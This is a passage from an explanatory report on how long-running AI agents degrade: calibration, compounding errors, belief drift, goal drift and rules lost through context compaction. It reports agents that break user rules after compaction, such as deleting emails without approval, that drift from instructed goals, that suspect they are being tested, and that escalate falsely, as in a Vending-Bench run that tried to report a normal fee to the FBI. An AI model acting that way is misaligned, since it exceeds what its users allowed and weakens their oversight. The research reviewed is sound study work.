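The trained ability to rank answers carried over almost fully to the new sets. Calibration carried over only partly, with ECE seven times as high as on HotpotQA, though still about half that of the untrained model. When the model was trained on maths problems, calibration and ranking both got worse on new sets, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.25 and AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new kinds of question is often still high.

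Models trained this way also tend to use only a few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that right and wrong answers to coding questions shared the same values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the problem by first showing the model examples of well-calibrated confidence. With one training method, these examples raised the correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy across tasks from 0.62 to 0.98 in maths, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning.

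These models all answered single questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the Brier score to longer tasks. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter model stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed, and training scored each forecast against the final result. On ALFWorld, four versions of the reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

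Much of that improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, while 6 percent of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Forecasting 6 percent at every step would have given an ECE near zero, just as forecasting 30 percent for every claim did in the ten-claim example.

The ranking improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 in the first three steps. The agent got better at recognizing tasks it would fail, but not at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. That second skill improved early in the run in another environment, TextWorld, but Hathidara trained the agent again for TextWorld, so the result doesn't show that calibration carries over to new tasks. The charity would especially need the agent to tell good attempts from bad ones, because it has already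 chosen the task and wants to know whether this week's run is going well.

### Why the level depends on outcomes

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. An agent can therefore rank its work perfectly while its confidence is far too high or far too low, and it can't tell which from the ranking. In the ten-claim example, the agent would have to find out that three of its five "90 percent" claims were true before it could change 90 to 60.

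Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. The outcome data corrected the overall level of its confidence, cutting ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Its confidence still separated successes from failures poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

Some methods bring the overall level of confidence closer to accuracy without using outcomes. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut the same model's ECE to 0.30, but it lowered confidence in correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount, 11 and 12 points. With the other two models, it lowered confidence more in incorrect patches, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Lowering all confidence estimates helps when they are too high. It would have made Claude's forecasts worse at the three-quarter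 mark, when they were already 10 points too low, and an agent can't tell which way to adjust without outcomes.

Outcomes from other tasks are sometimes enough for calibration. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a general version of their program on seven datasets and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 of a version trained on GAIA itself. But the ECE of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam also came from a program trained on other tasks. When an agent starts an unfamiliar job, it is unclear which of these cases the job resembles more.

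The main exception is work that the agent can check completely. A model that has tested its solution to a SAT problem against every clause can justifiably be almost certain of it, whatever its past record. The agent can't check most of the charity's notes that way without the original papers. On Friday, it might be able to rank its 200 notes by how doubtful they are, to help the charity choose which papers to reopen first. But it would need the papers to learn whether five of the notes are wrong or fifty.

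## How errors and beliefs build up during a run

The charity could have five wrong notes by Friday or fifty, depending on how errors accumulate. Errors could occur at a steady rate all week, or early ones could make later ones more likely.

### The compounding calculation

Anadkat's estimate for a 20-step workflow is one case of a general formula. If every step succeeds with probability p, no step affects another and a single mistake ruins the run, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. The length at which the chance of success falls to s is

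n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 90% chance of no mistake | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 14 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this formula, usually cited as bad news for agents, also means that small gains in per-step accuracy can make feasible runs much longer. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long.

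Two of the assumptions fail in practice, because agents can undo some errors and because p changes during a run.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes one way it might change:

error chance at a step = base error chance + c × expected number of earlier errors

If the base chance is 1 percent and c is 0.01, each earlier error adds one percentage point to the chance of another. The expected chance of an error then grows by 1 percent per step, like compound interest.

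| Steps | Expected errors at a constant 1% | Expected errors if each adds a point | Error chance at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 3 | 18.8 | 19.6% |

The paper doesn't fit c to any data, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the effect. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is 37 percent in both cases, because the extra risk starts only after the first error. An estimate based on pⁿ can therefore correctly predict how many runs are perfect while greatly underestimating the number of errors in the rest.

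### Bad history or just a long one

Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total it started from was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

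Among Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest nearly always got the first turn right. That turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. But within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also kept falling as the runs went on.

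That fall could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in each version, so differences in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They argue that training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning differs from the blind spot that Tsui measured because the model makes new errors rather than leaving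 existing ones uncorrected.

In larger models, the effect of length mostly disappeared, but self-conditioning remained. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Prompting the models to check their work didn't fix this. At each turn, the researchers told the model to recheck its last total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the prompt. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recalculation. By turn 80, recalculating the total means adding 80 numbers, which is itself a long task in which the model can make mistakes.

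Deleting the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. A short window hides most of the bad examples, but it also shortens the context, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each change. The method suits this task because the model needs only the latest total from the past, though any error in that total carries forward. Using the same method on the charity's agent would remove Monday's rule against contacting anyone from its context.

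### Reasoning models and their own failed attempts

Reasoning models seemed unaffected by their earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh each turn and didn't refer back to its previous answers.

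If the second explanation is the main one, the immunity might disappear when an agent has to use its earlier reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to this: they showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong worked solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table averages the scores of five of these models over four sets of competition maths problems.

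| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution shown | Two wrong solutions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

Reasoning doesn't protect every model. GPT-OSS 20B lost about two thirds of its score after seeing one wrong solution. The two strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, and chance could explain some of that because the four sets contain just 60 problems in total. Premise 3 looks true for the weaker models and close to false for the strongest ones in this test, which are about a year old.

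The wrong solutions came from three of the open-weight models, so a model was often reading another model's mistake. But Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS 20B repeatedly revise its own solution, and its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. The similarity between two solutions can be measured in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Even after the warning, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts written from scratch did. Some models recovered when they had worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, but GPT-OSS 20B didn't. An agent that learns of a mistake may therefore do better to start again without the failed attempt in its context.

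Errors in the context can also make a model more confident. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the conversations of open-weight models. When the models then answered wrongly, they often repeated one of those answers, and they became more susceptible as the number of wrong answers grew. Because the wrong answers were random, the models weren't simply repeating mistakes they were already inclined to make. The entropy of the models' answers also fell, a sign of greater confidence. Errors in an agent's history can therefore make it less accurate and more confident at the same time.

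It is harder to tell how often this happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own history or may have a weakness that would produce the same mistake in an empty context. Nobody reran these tasks with the errors removed to check which was the cause.

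### Views that change with reading

Unlike a running total, many of the beliefs an agent forms during a long task have no right answer, or none that anyone can look up, and these beliefs can shift too.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long activity. In one part of the study, each model chose to support or oppose 51 survey statements on political subjects such as gun control and abortion. It also carried out small tasks in which the available actions implied a position, and another model judged which side each action was on. Between the two rounds of testing, the model either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched such a figure online. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive.

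The table gives the percentage of stated positions and actions that changed.

| Model | Stated, after reading | Actions, after reading | Stated, after research | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
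| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Doing research changed agents' stated views less than reading did, probably because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found. After doing research, GPT-5 changed under 2 percent of its stated positions but almost 10 percent of its actions, so asking an agent whether its views have changed may not reveal much about what it will do.

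The experiment placed conservative philosophy only in Grok 4's context, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, describes the model as having been "trained" on it. Grok 4's weights didn't change, so a fresh conversation would start from the model's original views. The 27.2 percent figure covers progressive texts as well as conservative ones.

These percentages count changes in either direction, many of which cancelled out. The share of Grok 4's stated positions that were conservative rose by 2.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 15.2 points after progressive ones. If about 27 percent of its answers changed in the conservative case, roughly 15 percent moved towards the text and 12 percent away from it. Some of those answers might have changed on a second asking even without the text. The net shifts still followed the politics of the text, so the effect is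 real, but conservative texts shifted Grok 4 much less than "more than a quarter" suggests.

Discussion had larger effects. Geng and colleagues paired models from different developers and had them argue for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions after open debate, and 72.7 percent when the other model set out to persuade it with information. Its actions changed in 40.6 percent of cases after debate and 43.3 percent after persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 changed about a quarter of its stated positions but around 40 percent of its actions. In the persuasion tests, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

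### Telling drift from learning

A research agent that never changed its mind after reading would be useless. Belief drift is the part of the change that good evidence doesn't justify, and probability theory gives a way to separate it from the rest. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose the charity's agent starts with even odds that free breakfasts improve attendance. It then reads a study whose result is three times as likely if they do as if they don't, so the odds should become 3 to 1. Later, the agent rereads its own note about the study. Once the agent has read the study, it is equally likely to write that note whether or not the claim is true, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. If they rise to 9 to 1, the agent has counted the study twice.

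The same rule implies that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter and that irrelevant text shouldn't change the odds. One test is to give a fresh copy of the model each piece of evidence once, in a different order, without the agent's notes or anything else from the week, and ask it the same question several times. If its answers match the agent's, the agent's change of view is ordinary learning. If they stay closer to the original view, the difference between its answers and the agent's is drift.

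If the agent chooses the evidence for the test, it might leave out whatever it has come to ignore. A view can also pass the test and still be wrong. The agent may have searched for evidence on only one side, or both copies may misjudge the evidence in the same way.

Geng and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. They hid the sentences in each text that were most similar in meaning to the survey question, and separately showed the model only those sentences. Grok 4 changed 27 of 30 answers after reading the full conservative texts, far above its overall rate, though this was on a small selection of texts and questions. With the 200 most relevant sentences hidden, it again changed 27 of 30. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. If so, these changes are drift.

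But Grok 4 also changed 27 of 30 answers when it saw only the 200 relevant sentences. Either part of the text was enough to change answers on its own, so the result doesn't show which part caused the changes when both were present. Similarity in meaning is also a poor way to identify evidence, because a sentence on the history of property rights might be a good argument about gun control without resembling the question.

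GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its stated positions when the other model offered information and 64.4 percent when the other model cited the support of high-status people. GPT-OSS 120B changed 24.4 percent with either method. An endorsement can be weak evidence, but on a moral dilemma it should probably count for much less than relevant facts. The similar rates look like drift, or at least a poor ability to tell what counts as a reason.

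### A year of running a vending machine

Those experiments isolate one effect at a time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) instead had agents run a whole simulated business and observed what went wrong. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. It had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each task was easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words). The model's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the agent had a notepad and two searchable stores for anything older.

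Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and every model had runs in which its performance broke down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with the $844 that a person made in one five-hour attempt. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

The breakdowns often began when the agent wrongly assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. Its instruction to stock the machine then produced an error, which it could have resolved by waiting a few hours. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When it noticed that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The fee was accurate outside evidence that the business was still open, but by then the agent took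 it as proof of theft.

A full context didn't seem to be why the models stopped making sales. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 51 days after its context filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens of context, worse with 30,000 and worse again with 60,000.

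These agents already had the kind of sliding window that helped with the running totals, but it didn't correct their false beliefs, probably because those beliefs stayed in the window. An agent that thinks its business has collapsed keeps mentioning the collapse, so the newest 30,000 tokens repeat it as often as the oldest did. Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash insisted for hundreds of messages that it had failed, then reread an old delivery email, noticed the date and went back to selling.

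The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded. It runs for a simulated year, with 3,000 to 6,000 messages, better tools for notes and reminders, and suppliers who may cheat or go bankrupt. The score is the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, give or take $1,074. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse.

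The strongest agents can now stay coherent through a task several times longer than the one on which their predecessors broke down, though they receive plenty of outside information along the way, including sales figures, bank balances and supplier emails. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models still misremember prices all the time, but those errors no longer seem to end in collapse. The agents also have a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, though nobody appears to have tried that strategy.

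A true belief can also hurt an agent's performance. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that the model suspected throughout the run that it was being tested, remembered details from the original paper, and took bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers for traps. It was right that this was a test and that some suppliers were trying to cheat it. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

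At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs also began *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real businesses and real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Few new businesses would turn a profit in 77 hours, so these losses are weak evidence that errors were building up.

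## How an agent loses its goal or its rules

An agent's beliefs can stay accurate while its work moves away from what people asked for. In *goal drift*, an agent's behavior moves further and further from the goal or rules people gave it. Drift is hard to measure on most jobs because a good agent also changes its plans as it learns. If the charity's agent spends Wednesday reading about school buses, it may have drifted, or it may have discovered that late buses explain some of the attendance figures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of how to test military agents, lists telling the two apart as an open problem. Drift also tends to build up from actions that each look plausible, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so there may be no obvious moment when the agent went wrong.

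### Measuring drift with a stock portfolio

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of goal drift. In the test, an agent manages a simulated investment fund over a series of simulated quarters. Its instructions tell it either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. Some of the available stocks suit the first goal and the rest suit the second. Because the two goals call for opposite actions, researchers can measure when the agent departs from the one it was given.

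The researchers first run the agent with nothing to tempt it away from its goal, then run it again under test:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, untempted − the same share under test

An agent that puts 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks when untempted and 60 percent under test has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Scores range from 0 to 1, and an agent that does better under test than when untempted scores 0. A separate score measures inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

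In one test, the agent spent 30 quarters reading news articles and emails that favored the other goal, such as complaints from investors. None included an instruction to change goals. Once the agent strayed, it also began to see articles that praised its new strategy. All four models, which were from 2024, drifted. When the instructions simply said that the goal was to maximize profit, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the only goal and that the agent should completely ignore emissions. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of loose instructions, since a human fund manager would also pay attention to what investors want.

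Even with clear instructions, agents drifted when they had to switch goals. In this harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, 64 quarters, and under pressure from emails and news, it often failed to sell the polluting stocks it already held and scored 0.72 for inaction.

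To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. In most cases the agent drifted much less, so the distance between the instructions and its latest action wasn't the main cause. When they instead cleared the agent's context after the profit phase but kept its portfolio and instructions, drift no longer tended to increase with the length of the phase. The agent therefore seems to drift because it continues the pattern of past actions recorded in its context, much as in self-conditioning.

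In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, and drift rose as they added more strings. This is weaker evidence for copying, because most of the correlations with drift in the original test weren't statistically significant, and an agent that copies gibberish gets the highest drift score without pursuing any rival goal.

### Taking over a record that has drifted

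In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reported results for newer models in the same simulated fund. They changed the score so that an agent could recover fully from a temporary lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

An agent with $8 million in the right stocks and $2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If it moves the $2 million into the right stocks, its score returns to 0.

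The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o-mini still drifted under the same instructions, so the improvement comes from the models and not just from clearer wording.

That steadiness often failed when a model took over from a weaker one. The researchers took a 30-quarter record of GPT-4o-mini drifting from its goal and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters, with the original goal still in the instructions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually added to it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. In a longer version, where a temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero within ten quarters. Because all the models continued the same record, their ranking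 in the pressure test could partly reflect that record.

Many of the failures were narrower than adopting a new goal. In the version with the temporary goal, models often put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. In one run, Qwen noted that it had received no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, including existing investments. When they left that detail out of the instructions in the pressure test, even GPT-5-mini struggled to recover. An agent can apparently understand its current goal and still treat earlier decisions as settled. On Thursday, the charity's agent could likewise apply the right standard to new papers but keep those it had accepted under a looser standard on Monday.

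A model's own past actions can influence it in the same way. In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to minimizing emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched immediately. In one run, the Claude model with reasoning decided that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate", although its purchases had been correct until the edit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept buying for profit.

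An agent's obedience to its system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, was a poor predictor of its resistance to goal drift, at least among the few models Menon and colleagues tested. They followed the system prompt with a user message that asked for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. Qwen obeyed it the next most often, even though it drifted easily in the other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, yet it had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt itself changed.

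Inherited drift was also less common in a second simulation, in which the agent set the order of the queue in an emergency room. It was instructed to put insured patients first, whatever their condition, while messages and patient deaths pressured it to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that the job's simpler choices made recovery easier. The drift score measures only departure from the instructed goal, so an agent that began treating the sickest patients first would count as drifting.

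### Rules that a summary leaves out

The goal stayed in the agent's instructions throughout the stock tests, but a rule can also disappear from an agent's context. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting them anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

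*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduced a benchmark, ConstraintRot, to measure how often this happens. In each run, the agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, does routine work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final action. Seven models attempted nine such tasks, three times each, under several conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
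|---|---|
| Rule never given | 47% |
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Rule given, then compacted | 30% |

The 30 percent is an average of rates that varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59 percent of runs after compaction, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4 percent and GLM-5.1 in none.

Compliance depended on whether the rule survived in the summary, which three other models judged for 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40 percent of the 63 where it hadn't. (Chen's more often quoted split, 0 and 38 percent, comes from a larger pool that isn't limited to ordinary compaction.) The 40 percent is close to the 47 percent for agents that never received a rule, so omitting a rule from the summary seems to have much the same effect as never giving it to the agent.

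Compaction weakened company rules far more than norms that the models had learned in training. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as spending limits and approved email recipients, but by only 6 points for norms such as not disclosing personal data and not destroying a production database. Models refuse many requests to violate those norms even without instructions, because the norms are in their weights, which compaction doesn't change. A rule specific to one organization, such as the charity's rule against contacting anyone, may exist only in the context. Writing to a study's author for missing data is normal research practice, so the model's training would give it no reason to avoid doing so.

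Using the five company rules, Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer and not the agent, but the acting model matters too. The summarizer's role is well supported, since violations stayed low with GLM's summaries whichever model acted on them. But the same DeepSeek summaries led to violations in 93 percent of runs when DeepSeek acted on them and only 33 percent when Claude did. Each figure comes from just 15 runs.

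The summaries in these experiments were very short, which probably exaggerates the effect of one compaction. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. But long runs go through many compactions, and in a separate test violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds.

### Why the goal outlasts the rules

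Longer and more realistic runs show the same loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing software from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no disguised reuse of the original in place of new code. The harness included an explicit instruction to preserve the user's constraints in summaries, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth almost two, and the thirtieth 2.65.

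About one of the three rules survived ten rounds of summarizing. Hardly any would have survived if every summary had lost the same fraction of the remaining rules as the first one did. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that the average combines models that omit few rules with models that omit many. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Once a rule is gone, nothing in the context restores it, because each new summary builds on the last.

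Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about which features to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model summarizing its work keeps what it needs to continue. An agent can also reread its files to work out what it is building, but the files don't show what the user told it not to touch.

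Overall, those summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues placed a single rule near the start of about 100,000 tokens of other text and mostly used smaller models to summarize it. The rule survived only 17 percent of the time on average. With a shorter history of 10,000 tokens of tool-using work, about 90 percent of the rules survived. How much an agent loses depends heavily on its model, its harness and when compaction happens, so no single percentage describes agents in general.

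Evidence from late 2026 suggests that strong agents rarely lose their goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spend hours and about a thousand model calls building a browser game, with several compactions during the run. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan completely at first and 91.4 percent of the time in the last quarter of the run, but its work always served the goal. Nearly all of the work outside the plan was on things such as additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 scored 96.1 percent for staying on its goal, and 99.3 percent when the researchers excluded violations of rules about how to work.

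An agent that remembers its goal but not its limits can do damage while appearing to work normally. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary office and technical tasks, such as managing a mailbox or a calendar. Each task could be finished in an allowed way or by a forbidden shortcut. Agents broke the limits in none of 100 runs when the compacted history included them, and in 87 percent of runs when the researchers deliberately left them out. Urgent deadlines had little effect on their own. The experiment shows what happens when a rule is missing, but not how often rules go missing.

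Models can also stop following some rules that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested formatting rules during a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost perfectly. Gamage attributes the decay to the growing amount of text competing for the model's attention. Part of the difference may also be that each incident number stays in the context as an example to follow, while obeying a ban leaves no such reminder. Models are strongly inclined to use bullet points, and nobody has shown that bans on harmful actions decay in the same way.

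### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy is for the harness to keep a copy of each rule outside the summary and insert it again after every compaction. In ConstraintRot, this used about 47 tokens per compaction and brought violations after ordinary compaction back to 0 percent for all seven models. In a separate test with three models, agents with the reinserted rule completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in their full context, so the remedy didn't make them overcautious.

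Re-insertion didn't always work that well. Wang and colleagues reconstructed Yue's inbox problem with an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B. The model deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction but in 30 afterwards. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, it still did so in 13 sessions. Errors in the compaction summary may explain some of these deletions. In one session, the summary described the user's request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, and restating the rule would not have corrected that description.

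Someone or something also has to recognize the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The model caught over 90 percent of the rules in each of their three test settings. When agents had to choose between two options, they chose the permitted one in 93 to 96 percent of tests with the list attached, up from about 54 percent with the summary alone. Such a list would miss rules that people expect but never state.

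Training can also help. OpenAI's long-running model stayed aligned for longer after it was trained to remember instructions, though OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI had paused internal use of the model after unwanted behavior, and before restoring access it also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. It then saw no serious circumvention of safeguards for several weeks, but because it had made both changes, it is unclear how much the training contributed.

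None of these remedies requires external correction during the run. Re-inserting a rule only repeats text the agent was already given, and that text is the same whether or not the agent has broken the rule. Good engineering could therefore largely prevent agents from forgetting rules, even if nobody checks their work, which is true of few other ways that agents get worse over a long run.

### Whether the agent's values have changed

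An agent that obeys a rule on Monday and breaks it on Thursday may have come to care about different things, but there could also be several other explanations. These explanations predict different results from two simple checks: restating the rule and letting the agent continue, and giving a fresh copy of the model the same rule and choice without the week's history.

| Explanation | Agent after hearing the rule again | Fresh copy that sees the rule |
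|---|---|---|
| It forgot the rule | Obeys | Obeys |
| It is copying its earlier actions | May keep breaking it | Obeys |
| It always pursued its goal beyond permitted means | Keeps breaking it | Breaks it too |
| Its values changed during the run | Keeps breaking it | Obeys |

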